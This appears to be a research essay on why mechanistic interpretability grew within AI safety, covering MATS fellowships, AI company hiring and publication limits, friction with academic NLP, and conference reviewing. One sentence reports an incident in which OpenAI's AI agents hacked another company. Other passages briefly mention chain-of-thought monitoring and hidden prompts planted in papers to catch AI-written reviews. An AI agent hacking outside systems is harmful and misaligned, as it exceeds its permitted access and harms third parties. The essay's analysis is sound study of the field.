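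Alumni who were doing well may have been more likely to reply, and those who had left the field may have ignored the survey. The true publication rate could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the non-respondents had published anything, to 85%, if all of them had, so the 68% figure could be far too high. The survey also can't show how much better the fellows did than similar people who never attended.

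When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them in hiring, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned legible career capital (credentials and results that an employer can easily recognise). One respondent said that skills and a workshop paper from MATS had led directly to a job in alignment. A fellowship can improve someone's research and also make it easier for employers to recognise, and alumni would find it hard to separate the two effects. Other respondents were less positive. One said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and were unsure whether the change was for the better.

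The survey did not compare interpretability with other topics. MATS noted that mechanistic interpretability was a common interest among those who planned to continue in research, but some of them would have had that interest before they applied.

### Creating demand or meeting it

In the comments on the retrospective, Kidd and Akash, a commenter who works on AI policy, argued about where fellows' interests came from. Fellows had named Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI as the organisations they most wanted to see at a careers fair. Kidd attributed this partly to the many fellows studying interpretability, since those companies had some of the field's leading teams. Akash replied that MATS chose both the mentors and the fellows, so it could not treat the fellows' interests as independent of its own choices. He also suspected that some people chose topics because they wanted to work at the companies.

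For comparison, Akash cited ERA, another AI safety fellowship, which had given about two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. Redwood Research's training programme in late 2022 taught only mechanistic interpretability. Programmes recruiting for the same field within two years of each other could therefore produce very different researchers. This supports Akash's view that a fellowship has a choice, though ERA presumably attracts applicants who already want to work on policy.

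Kidd replied that MATS could only offer the mentors it could get. For its next two programmes, it had approached 25 researchers in AI governance, policy and national security, and seven more people had expressed interest. Interpretability had no such shortage; Kidd reported that it was the most popular topic among both the 1,331 fellow applicants and the 54 mentor applicants for those programmes.

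Those preferences are good evidence that demand existed, but MATS may have helped create it. People apply to a programme because of what it is known for, and by then MATS was known for Nanda's stream. Some would-be mentors may also have learned interpretability at MATS. But people outside MATS showed the same preference. Segerie reported that nearly all the final projects in ARENA's June 2023 course were on interpretability, and participants there had no need to please a MATS mentor.

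MATS also asked its winter 2023-24 fellows what they would have done without the programme. About 37% would have done alignment research anyway, most of them without a mentor. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. MATS therefore seems to have brought some people into the field and helped others already in it. It didn't ask which topic they would have studied, so the answers don't show whether the programme steered their choice of topic.

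The mentors might have taught interpretability even without MATS. Some said they would have spent the winter mentoring for another programme, and the Astra Fellowship was running in Berkeley at the same time. For 74% of mentors, the work took time from projects they were already pursuing outside MATS. Far fewer mentors than expected found that the programme had advanced their own agenda, which MATS attributed to first-time mentors expecting too much from ten weeks.

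MATS seems mostly to have met an existing demand for interpretability and then, from 2024, to have held it back. In winter 2024-25 it could have filled more places with interpretability mentors but chose not to. The field grew anyway, with the preprint count in *A genealogy of AI safety* rising by 400 between 2024 and 2025. Even if all 18 interpretability fellows from that winter had written two preprints each, they would account for only 36 of those.

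MATS probably had more influence on which kinds of interpretability people pursued. When it asked mentors about the biggest effect of their mentoring, one credited an earlier cohort with "the whole line of steering vectors". Another said that a project to benchmark interpretability methods would not otherwise have happened. These are the mentors' own estimates, and other groups might have had the same ideas a little later. But steering vectors became a standard interpretability tool, and Casper had complained in 2023 that the field lacked benchmarks.

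Fellows also founded organisations that could set their own research directions. One summer 2024 fellow co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. A respondent to the alumni survey wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Apollo later compiled the list of open problems that Schmidt Sciences had commissioned, so a fellowship helped produce an organisation that then advised a funder on what interpretability researchers should do next.

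## What AI companies hired for and let out

Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were the companies that MATS fellows most wanted to meet at a careers fair, and all three paid well. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (December 2025). The companies' spending was also large by philanthropic standards. In early 2025, Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's team for the safety of advanced AI, was unsure whether Open Philanthropy had spent more on technical safety research than Google had spent on his team.

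Such jobs can influence people who never get one, because applicants choose projects that they expect an employer to value.

### What the companies asked for

In July 2023, Anthropic planned to hire "a few people" for interpretability research over two or three months and then slow down while the team settled, according to an early version of its job notice *Research Scientist, Interpretability*. The new researchers would reverse-engineer language models, focusing largely on superposition, the problem that sparse autoencoders were later meant to solve. Anthropic wanted applicants with a strong record in any science and some previous work on interpretability. It told them that most of the team had come from other fields, such as physics, biology and software engineering, and that reproducing a published result would count as relevant experience.

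A newcomer could meet that last condition with a small project on a public model. Someone who spent the same months on a theoretical problem and got stuck, as Wentworth's Alice did, would have had less to show. But any team is likely to prefer applicants who have tried its kind of work, so the condition doesn't prove that Anthropic favoured interpretability over other safety research.

Anthropic kept the same requirements for scientists in a later version of its job ad, written after it found millions of features in one of its production models, but it raised its requirements for engineers. An earlier version of *Research Engineer, Interpretability* called for significant software experience and a wish to learn about interpretability. The later version called for at least five to ten years of building software and some experience of AI research.

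| Role | Annual salary | Experience wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientist, Anthropic, 2023 | $280,000–$600,000 | A strong record in any science and some interpretability work |
| Research scientist, Anthropic, later notice | $315,000–$560,000 | The same |
| Research engineer, Anthropic, later notice | $315,000–$560,000 | 5–10 or more years of building software and some AI research |
| Alignment interpretability researcher, OpenAI | $295,000–$500,000 | Research in machine learning or a related field, and strong engineering skills |

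The OpenAI figures come from a copy of OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Interpretability* on a jobs site. OpenAI wanted the person hired to guide the work towards "demonstrable usefulness" and methods that would scale. In March 2026 it advertised another post, *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), for someone to plan and carry out work in mechanistic interpretability on a team that described its style as collaborative and driven by curiosity.

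Google DeepMind started a subteam for applied interpretability in 2025, to make its production models safer with methods that use the models' internals. The subteam would start with Arthur Conmy, the former MATS fellow, and one new hire. The company expected the new hire to spend half their time on original research and half on putting existing methods into use, and to have much less freedom than a PhD student. If a method did no better than a simple alternative, such as changing a model's instructions, the subteam would move to another problem.

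The subteam also hoped to influence researchers outside the company. Its members thought their close ties to the interpretability community, through MATS and elsewhere, would let them shift some of that community's priorities towards methods that worked in practice. This is unusually direct evidence that they intended to steer the field, though it doesn't show that they succeeded.

Shah's safety researchers could mostly choose their own topics, as long as they persuaded him that a project could plausibly reduce risk and found enough colleagues to keep it moving. He guessed that his own views determined about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number made up. The need for colleagues probably favours topics that many people already work on, such as circuits, because collaborators are easier to find.

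By 2026, newcomers interested in safety could choose from more kinds of work at AI companies. OpenAI was recruiting for a team that studies whether people can monitor the written reasoning of AI models. It told applicants in *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* that it already used such monitoring on its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, expected their team to put more effort into deploying its research, mainly on alignment and control. They also planned to adapt interpretability methods to models that reason without writing their thoughts down.

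Farquhar and Shah were open to different types of candidates but wanted people who took extreme risks from AI seriously. They found this hard to judge from a CV, so they asked applicants whose past jobs didn't make this concern obvious to explain their motives in a short note.

### Would interpretability make better products?

Some people in AI safety suspect that companies favour interpretability because it could improve their products. They compare interpretability research with the American space programme, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket at a chosen point on the Moon requires much of the same technology as hitting a Soviet city with a missile. A company that understands its model's internals might find wasted computation or abilities that the model isn't using. Researchers who believed they were working only on safety would then be helping to build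 more powerful systems sooner.

The comparison is weaker than it seems. Less than half of the Apollo budget went to launch vehicles, and NASA adapted military rockets more often than the military adapted NASA's. When safety researchers debated the argument in October 2024, sceptics also said that nobody had traced a major gain in AI capability to interpretability.

The best candidates were new model designs such as H3 and Hyena, meant to handle long texts with less computation than a standard transformer. Their developers named mechanistic interpretability among their inspirations because it had helped them think about what simpler designs could not do. Potts and Segerie probably had such work in mind when they credited research on induction heads with leading to better designs. But researchers had studied models on toy tasks long before, and the sceptics knew of no such design that had contributed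 to a leading model.

Interpretability could also have helped in ways that are hard to trace. A good mathematics textbook improves the work of many engineers, though none of them could point to a product that depended on it. Olah's research may similarly have changed how people at AI companies think about neural networks. That would be an odd reason for the companies to invest, since a business guided by short-term profit would tend to neglect benefits that its competitors share. But some companies do plan far ahead and might invest anyway.

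Companies' published research gives a rough test of the commercial argument. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 24% of them, second to methods for improving human feedback, at 39%. Human feedback has obvious commercial value because it makes chatbots more helpful. By contrast, the companies published only one paper on deliberately building misaligned models for study, and none on controlling models that might be misaligned.

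Delaney and colleagues credited Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although their overall count for the category was 19. If interpretability were an obvious way to improve products, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should have wanted it about as much. Delaney and colleagues suggested that Anthropic's emphasis might come from its own values and history. Olah and several colleagues had worked on circuits before they joined the company, so this explanation is at least as plausible as a commercial one.

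Delaney and colleagues also considered incentives other than better products. Most customers would not notice progress in interpretability, but technically skilled applicants would, so it could help a company recruit. Rules requiring companies to explain automated decisions could favour the company that understood its models best. The same rules could also make companies wary of interpretability, because better tools might encourage governments to demand more explanations. These are reasoned guesses about what would benefit a company, and they don't show what its managers intended.

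Since 2024, companies have tried harder to put interpretability to use. Anthropic has a project on "interpretability architectures" in which its interpretability researchers work with its pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI wanted to build models whose internals are easier to understand. Both projects could affect the design of future products, but the aim may be to make models easier to inspect, even if they perform somewhat worse.

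At Google DeepMind, Conmy worked on safeguards that use the internals of production models to deal with breaches of the company's current safety policies. This required difficult changes to the highly optimised code that runs the models, and later projects could reuse that code. Even so, his team said in 2025 that companies were using extremely few interpretability techniques in production. The start-up Goodfire has bet more clearly on interpretability, since its business depends on it.

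Potts went further and argued that the best interpretability techniques are often those that can directly improve models. Sceptics can no longer say that companies have no practical use for interpretability. Their narrower reply, that it has not made models much more capable, has held up better. A safeguard can make a product easier to sell without making the model more capable, and investment in Goodfire shows what investors expect rather than what the methods have achieved. However, a company that had found a large gain might keep it secret.

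### Skills that are worth money elsewhere

A separate argument is that newcomers may choose interpretability as a safe option. It teaches them to run experiments on large neural networks, a skill AI companies pay well for. A young researcher could therefore become an ordinary machine learning engineer if safety work didn't suit her or the funding ended. The argument could hold even if interpretability never improved a product.

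It may also suit employers, because companies already know how to judge code and experiments, while many of their managers would struggle to assess an essay on what it means for an AI system to have goals. Some people in the 2024 debate suspected that Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported interpretability internships and mentoring partly for this reason and partly because recruits might later move into product work.

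Others thought this unlikely, especially for Nanda's stream at MATS. They doubted that anyone at Google DeepMind saw the stream as a way to recruit product engineers, and did not think the company funded it directly. One of them found the motive more plausible for junior hiring on Anthropic's interpretability team. But Anthropic advertised for experienced engineers and for scientists with a strong record, which gives no sign that it was training product staff this way, though internships may have worked differently.

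Google DeepMind did contribute its employees' time. In the year to early 2025, about ten members of Shah's team supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. When staff wanted to work on something important that didn't need the company's models or computing power, Shah was more likely to recommend doing it through MATS or another outside collaboration. That reason for mentoring is unrelated to recruiting product engineers. Farquhar and Shah later wrote that many alumni of the team's mentoring were working full-time on safety, some at Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI. They gave no numbers, and they had an interest in making the programme look good.

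One critic thought that Google DeepMind would have let its employees spend less time mentoring if machine learning researchers had respected the resulting papers less. That could be true even if no manager thought about recruitment. The claim is very hard to check, because nobody can observe how the company would have treated a mentor whose fellows wrote philosophy papers.

The skills do overlap. Anthropic gave its engineers tasks such as spreading training across many processors and handling petabytes of activations, which would be useful experience for building almost any large model. But it expected applicants to know much of this already. People who enjoy engineering may be drawn to interpretability because it lets them use what they know, as Segerie said he had been. In that case, their existing skills would explain their choice of topic, even if they had no later career in mind. Interpretability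 projects are also easier to explain to an academic who has never thought about alignment.

The value of those skills may be changing. Farquhar and Shah allowed applicants to use AI coding agents in every engineering interview and expected most people who refused to use them to fail, because they cared mainly about how productive someone would be with these tools. A tidy codebase from a fellowship project is probably weaker evidence of ability than it was in 2022, though good judgement in choosing experiments should still count.

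The claims about newcomers' motives and managers' intentions rest entirely on testimony and informed opinion. Career records could provide better evidence. If people who joined interpretability teams moved into product work more often than colleagues from other safety teams, a hidden recruitment channel would be more plausible. To learn whether newcomers had planned such a move, someone would have to ask about their plans at the time they chose their topic, before they knew which offers they would get.

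### What staff could publish

Anthropic expected its interpretability researchers to share results inside and outside the company, and wanted people who liked writing up their findings even when an experiment showed nothing. OpenAI listed publishing among the duties of its interpretability researchers and promised "externally publishable results" in *Researcher, Alignment Science*, a job posting for a neighbouring team. Such promises help attract applicants, who may want published work to show their next employer.

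Transformer reported that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than the quality of the work. He said the process discouraged people from starting some projects, because they did not want to spend months on something they could never release.

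The effect could be large even if reviewers blocked few papers. Suppose a researcher expects a 90% chance of permission to publish a study of how a small public model does arithmetic, but a 40% chance for a study of dangerous behaviour in her company's main product. If she cares only about publishing, she would have to value the second paper more than 2.25 times as much as the first (0.9 ÷ 0.4) to choose it.

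Outsiders would also get a distorted picture of the company's work. If its staff completed 20 projects of each kind, it would release about 18 papers on arithmetic and 8 on dangerous behaviour. Arithmetic would account for 69% of the papers but only half of the projects.

The numbers are invented, but Delaney and colleagues gave a reason to expect such a difference. They considered mechanistic interpretability "relatively unproblematic to publish", whereas some research on resisting attacks could show attackers how to defeat a company's defences. Interpretability's 24% share of published safety papers may therefore be higher than its share of the companies' effort. Delaney and colleagues also left out research that companies shared in forms other than papers, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

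Interpretability researchers have another way to avoid publication restrictions. Google DeepMind told applicants that work involving confidential details of its Gemini models could often still be published if researchers removed those details or repeated the experiment on an open model. A study of how a particular product misbehaves is harder to move to another model. When the published experiment uses an open model, outsiders can see that the method works there but have to take the company's word that it works on the product.

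The pressure may also affect choices within interpretability. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. By that standard, a paper showing that people can recognise a model's features would be easier to release than one showing that the model hides its intentions. This is an inference, and some companies have published disappointing results, as Google DeepMind did with its tests of sparse autoencoders.

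Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, gave a more favourable account under his own name. He told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure and that people could still do research without an obvious use, though he suspected such research had become harder to do. He and the anonymous employee could both be right if they were describing different years or teams.

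There is somewhat firmer evidence about OpenAI's economic research. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* relays a Wired report that OpenAI had become more guarded about work suggesting AI could harm the economy. Wired's four sources said at least two members of the economic research team had left partly because of this. Soon after one of them, Tom Cunningham, left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI had to take responsibility for outcomes because it was bringing AI into the world. The memo records management's attitude, but it concerned economics, and Kwon did not tell anyone to withhold a paper.

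In October 2026, three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, disputed their dismissals. They warned in a public letter that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Balesni said the company had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

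OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and a research executive told staff that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*. The company also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its outside auditors. Before the dismissals, it let researchers from METR, which evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research examine internal records of an incident in which its AI agents hacked another company.

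The dismissals are documented, but the reasons for them and their effect on colleagues are disputed. Because the dispute is about contact with outsiders, it can't confirm the anonymous employee's account of how OpenAI reviews papers. If staff did become more cautious, projects that need an outside partner would probably suffer first, including independent tests of whether an interpretability method works on a company's newest model. OpenAI could show whether that happened by publishing how many papers and collaborations its staff proposed, and how many it approved, before and after October 2026.

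## What academic researchers objected to, and what conference reviewing rewarded

Academics who study language models complained that many newcomers to interpretability were repeating work that university researchers had published years earlier. Saphra and Wiegreffe gave the fullest account of this complaint in 2024. They described a second community, with its own money and forums, moving into an existing field. They thought academics then had good reasons to relabel their own work, which would explain part of the growth of "mechanistic interpretability" regardless of what anyone believed about safety.

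### Two communities, one kind of model

By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar. They trained probes, mapped which words a model attended to, and looked for single neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax.

Olah's work began in computer vision. In 2020 most people in machine learning still treated image recognition as the core of the subject. At that year's ICML, more than three times as many papers cited the leading vision conference as cited any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main academic body for NLP. Researchers usually interpreted image models with saliency maps, though doubts about them were growing. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from those maps, and his approach was new within computer vision.

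His group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, and many other researchers made the same move. In language, Saphra and Wiegreffe argue, the newcomers' goals and methods continued what NLP researchers were already doing. They make an exception for induction heads. Earlier studies had described single attention heads, while this work explained how pairs of heads act together, and it excited NLP researchers too. But several of the newcomers' favourite tools had older relatives:

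| Idea | Earlier work | Work in the newer community |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (replacing some of a model's activations with those from another input, to see what changes) | Two groups used it on neural networks in 2020 | Nanda's 2022 guide credited it to a paper from that year |
| Directions that carry meaning | Arithmetic with word vectors, popular from 2013 | Steering vectors, from about 2022 |
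| Sparse features | NLP research on sparse codes, from 2018 | Sparse autoencoders, from 2023 |
| Checks on whether an extracted feature means anything | Baselines and controls for probes, from about 2018 | Proposals to test autoencoder features by intervening on the model, 2024 |

Some of these pairs are closer than others. Activation patching is the same technique in both columns. Arithmetic with word vectors shows that a direction can carry meaning, but unlike a steering vector, it doesn't change how a running model behaves. Neglecting the checks probably did the most harm. A newcomer who knew that some early probes had seemed to work on random representations would have had reason to distrust an attractive feature before building on it.

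### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people used the word "mechanistic" in four ways:

| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds the causal steps inside a model between its input and its output |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the community that grew up around Olah's work and AI safety |
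| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

Suppose a linguist trains a probe to find verb tense in a model's activations. Her work is mechanistic in the broad technical sense, because she looks inside the model, but it isn't mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, because she hasn't shown that the model uses what the probe found. Whether it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on how she entered the field.

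Nanda's 2022 guide shows how hard it was to define the field by its methods. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique, because that paper had used it to edit a model. Olah's original distinction has also faded, since researchers in the newer community now use methods related to saliency maps. By 2026 the community's workshop included posters on probes, and some researchers had started to call reverse-engineering "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability.

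### Complaints about missing citations

The evidence of friction comes mostly from social media posts in 2023 and 2024. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP (the main workshop for interpretability in NLP), wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant research. Others joked that the newcomers reinvented probing every year. The posts show that several established researchers were annoyed, but not how common the duplication was. Someone could measure that by asking NLP experts to find the closest earlier result for each paper in a random sample from both communities.

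Belinkov was writing about a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which he also called important. The paper presented representation engineering, which Hendrycks later promoted as a better choice than mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks, one of the harshest critics of people who studied circuits, therefore shared their habit of overlooking NLP research.

Nanda gave a different reason for the lack of engagement. In the field's early years, he wrote that he had seldom found academic interpretability interesting or useful, though he had not read widely and admitted that he might just be prejudiced. He thought many academics judged an explanation by whether people found it helpful, which reveals little about what the model is doing, and that others were too fond of neat abstractions such as syntax trees. A researcher who thinks this will not cite much of the older literature even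 if she knows it. Many newcomers probably didn't know it, because the reading lists in popular guides to the field often started with work from 2021 or 2022.

The two groups also published in different places. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability work appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing at all, because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous systems. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have mistaken academics' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, when many academics did not know about the discussion.

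Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, so they have a stake in who gets the credit. But the organisers of the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, who were on the other side, also wrote that industry and academia were pursuing fairly separate lines of work, each with its own notation. They invited Saphra to join their panel. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular and warn academics not to take that energy for granted.

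### Why academics took up the name

"Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza," Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote of the attractions of mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at several elite universities discussed AI risk and interpretability over meals, and philanthropic funders had given millions of dollars in grants. A professor at Cornell Tech had noticed that mechanistic interpretability most excited researchers who had not yet started a PhD, so a professor who used the term could expect more applicants.

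These incentives were real, but Saphra and Wiegreffe don't name any academic who adopted the label because of them. Such cases are hard to identify. Belinkov, for example, could accept his Open Philanthropy grant without changing his subject.

The older venues have since adopted the newcomers' methods as well as their vocabulary. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2025 lists mechanistic interpretability among its topics, next to saliency and probing. One of the 28 full papers in its *Accepted Papers* introduces a benchmark for sparse autoencoders that uses pairs of contrasting stories. Academics may have taken up these methods because they were useful, because they attracted money, or both. It would help to compare each researcher's papers from before and after they first used the word "mechanistic", to see whether their methods changed or only the label.

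The division has become less sharp at the top of the field. About half of the 13 organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) held university posts. The others included staff of METR, of Google DeepMind, which hired interpretability researchers, and of MATS, a fellowship that trained them.

### From BlackboxNLP to ICML 2026

NLP researchers had their own interpretability venues well before the newcomers did. Wiegreffe (2024) dates the first BlackboxNLP workshop to November 2018 and the first interpretability track at an ACL conference to July 2020. Before then, many NLP researchers had struggled to find an audience for interpretability work.

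| Date | Venue | Size |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | First BlackboxNLP workshop | – |
| July 2020 | First interpretability track at an ACL conference | – |
| July 2024 | First Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, at ICML | 143 submissions, 93 accepted |
| November 2025 | Eighth BlackboxNLP workshop | 28 full papers accepted |
| December 2025 | Second Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, at NeurIPS | 320 submissions, over 600 attendees |
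| July 2026 | Third Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, at ICML | 801 submissions, about 200 places for posters in the room |

The newcomers mostly built their own venues instead of joining existing ones. Belinkov publicly invited them to submit to BlackboxNLP, and in 2023 its organisers held a panel on mechanistic interpretability. On that panel, Nanda conceded that his community had not made much use of NLP venues. ACL's rules on preprints had discouraged people who were used to posting results immediately, but ACL relaxed those rules in 2024.

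By 2025 the topic had also spread to other events. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues brought it back to computer vision with *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a workshop at the field's leading conference. The Actionable Interpretability Workshop at ICML that year had a separate track for papers from the main conference, so they did not need a second peer review.

Submissions to the three mechanistic interpretability workshops rose more than fivefold in two years, but the rules on which papers were eligible also changed. In 2024 the organisers turned away papers that a conference had already accepted, while *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* welcomed them. AI writing tools probably added to the total too. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions to 24%, and the workshop's chairs found these more likely to read as machine-written. Excluding single-author papers,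 submissions still rose from about 130 to about 600, so most of the increase came from papers with several authors.

The first workshop accepted 65% of submissions. The NeurIPS main conference accepted 24.5% (5,290 of 21,575), according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). A workshop paper is therefore a much weaker credential, though a recruiter who sees "ICML" on a CV may not notice the difference.

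Interpretability papers make up only about 1.2% of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, according to the language-model classification, which counted only work it labelled as AI safety. The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" appeared in about 0.5% of papers at five conferences in 2025. Attendees could easily overlook such a small share of the work. In *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, BorisTheBrave (2025) guessed that the main event had about half a dozen safety posters. The real number must have been far higher, since the same classification found hundreds of safety papers at the three conferences that year. He found much more safety work at the workshops and side events, where people with the same interest could meet.

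Getting a workshop accepted is also becoming harder. Workshop proposals to ICML rose by about two-thirds between 2025 and 2026, and it accepted only 18% of them. Its organisers judge proposals partly on whether the topic is promising and emerging. This may give researchers a reason to present their field as new, and "mechanistic interpretability" sounds newer than a subject that has had a workshop every year since 2018. For the 2026 event, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno offered a debate between researchers who want practical tools and those who still hope to reverse-engineer whole models.

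### When the work became publishable

Whether ease of publication explains the growth of interpretability depends on when the work became easy to publish. For NLP researchers, it was easy by about 2020. In the newer community, researchers had submitted only a few mechanistic papers to ICLR when Nanda was still explaining why such work was hard to publish. The results were often qualitative and did not fit benchmarks, and researchers had not agreed on which techniques to use or how to judge results. Nanda thought a responsible supervisor should often steer a PhD student away from the topic for the sake of the student's career.

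Some of these papers were accepted in 2023, when ICLR published a study by Nanda and colleagues of how a small network learned arithmetic and another group's account of a circuit in GPT-2. ICML held its first workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. Nanda, one of the organisers, called the workshop a "lagging indicator" that the field was gaining academic legitimacy.

People who entered mechanistic interpretability before 2023 were therefore choosing a topic likely to hurt their chances at conferences. They may still have wanted quick results that a mentor or grant officer could appreciate, but conference reviewing can't have attracted them to the field. Reviewing could have contributed to the later growth, because most of the increase in interpretability preprints came after 2023.

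It is less clear why conferences became more receptive. The first change, or at least the most visible, was that people who used to write forum posts began submitting papers. If researchers had submitted few papers before, conferences could have accepted only a few, however open-minded the reviewers were.

Reviewers probably changed more slowly. ICML requires authors to review submissions, so each new group of interpretability authors adds reviewers who know the methods. The organisers of the 2025 workshop also asked first authors to volunteer as reviewers. Such reviewers are better at spotting a weak circuit analysis but less likely to question whether another circuit analysis is needed.

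Benchmarks seem to have come too late to explain the first acceptances. A prize-winning paper at the 2024 workshop used models trained on board games to measure progress on sparse autoencoders, since researchers can compare the features in these models with the position on the board. The benchmark at BlackboxNLP came a year later. By then, authors could answer the objection that their field had no scores, which should have made their papers easier to judge.

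ICLR publishes rejected papers as well as accepted ones, along with their reviews, so its records would help separate these explanations. If authors were the main cause, submissions on mechanistic interpretability would have risen sharply while their acceptance rate, compared with other topics, stayed about the same. If reviewers had become more sympathetic, that rate would have risen too. Better papers could also have raised it, so someone would have to read the reviews to check whether complaints about missing benchmarks or unfamiliar methods became rarer.

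### What a reviewer can check

Suppose a paper presents a new kind of sparse autoencoder. A reviewer can search for earlier versions, check that the authors compared theirs with the best of them, and see whether it reconstructs a model's activations more accurately. She can't tell whether its features would reveal what a dangerous model was planning, because the authors tested it on a small public model with no such plans. She therefore has no basis for scoring the paper on that question, even if she cares about it.

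The organisers' published criteria fit this example. Reviewers for the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop judged papers on originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop's topics. They did not have to read appendices, so an author could follow the rules and still put a failed test in an appendix that few reviewers would read. In 2025 the organisers wanted authors to argue convincingly that their work furthered the field, meaning that it improved people's ability to understand networks from their internal states (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). An author could meet that standard without mentioning danger.

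Funders and fellowships asked for more than conferences did. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call and MATS's research plans both required an argument that the work would reduce a danger. A researcher could therefore write a careful safety argument to win a grant, then drop it from the conference paper without penalty. Most reviewers at a general machine learning conference have no special knowledge of AI risk, so this isn't a failure of peer review. But it does mean that a grant officer can learn little about whether work is relevant to safety from its acceptance by a conference.

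The workshops did push against some bad habits. In 2024 the organisers acknowledged the criticism that researchers relied on hand-picked toy tasks, and asked for cases where mechanistic methods won a "fair fight" against strong alternatives. They also welcomed rigorous negative results, software and tutorials, and the following year they added replications and critiques. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) warned that the organisers would reject papers that hid or played down serious limitations, and said reviewers would assess whether others could reproduce the work.

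The 2024 prizes suggest that the workshop's organisers did value rigour over easy demonstrations. Judging by their titles, three of the five winning papers tested or questioned the field's own methods. One applied formal hypothesis tests to circuits, another examined problems with a common way of finding causes inside a network, and the third was the study of board games. None of the five titles mentioned deception or any other dangerous behaviour. However, a prize committee can give five papers far more attention than reviewers can give hundreds, so the reviewers may not have rewarded rigour as consistently.

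AI-generated papers have made reviewing harder. In 2026 the workshop's chairs ran every submission and review through software that detects machine-written text. They often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims, and they rejected 59 of the 801 papers before review for incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references. A professional-looking paper is no longer evidence that someone put effort into writing it.

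Some reviewers used AI too. The software flagged the whole text of 17% of reviews. Among 24 largely machine-written papers that had at least one machine-written and one human-written review, the machine-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, and the software detects a style of writing, which doesn't show who did the thinking. Over 90% of the papers the organisers highlighted had little or no flagged text.

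Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports a much larger experiment at the ICML main conference. Organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on AI and others to a policy that allowed limited help. The choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. But in a later survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using AI anyway, so the experiment can't show what reviews would look like if nobody used AI. ICML also hid instructions in papers that would make an AI system write telltale phrases. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, ICML caught about 2% of authors using AI to review and rejected their own papers.

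### Should safety researchers publish in academic venues?

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, argued in 2023 that safety researchers should make their work legible to academics. According to Transformer, when he asked people outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were busy with other things. Krueger concluded that the problem was incentives, and suggested that funding might have to depend on legible results. He also warned that some claims on LessWrong led established academics to dismiss the people who posted there.

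One critic replied that researchers already had too much incentive to produce signs of progress instead of progress, because grants, jobs and status depended on those signs. The critic thought that aiming for a conference could halve the real work done on some projects, or worse if it changed what people chose to study. The published work would then have to be at least twice as useful to make up for the loss. The critic thought a preprint, or a blog post without the community's jargon, could reach machine learning researchers just as well.

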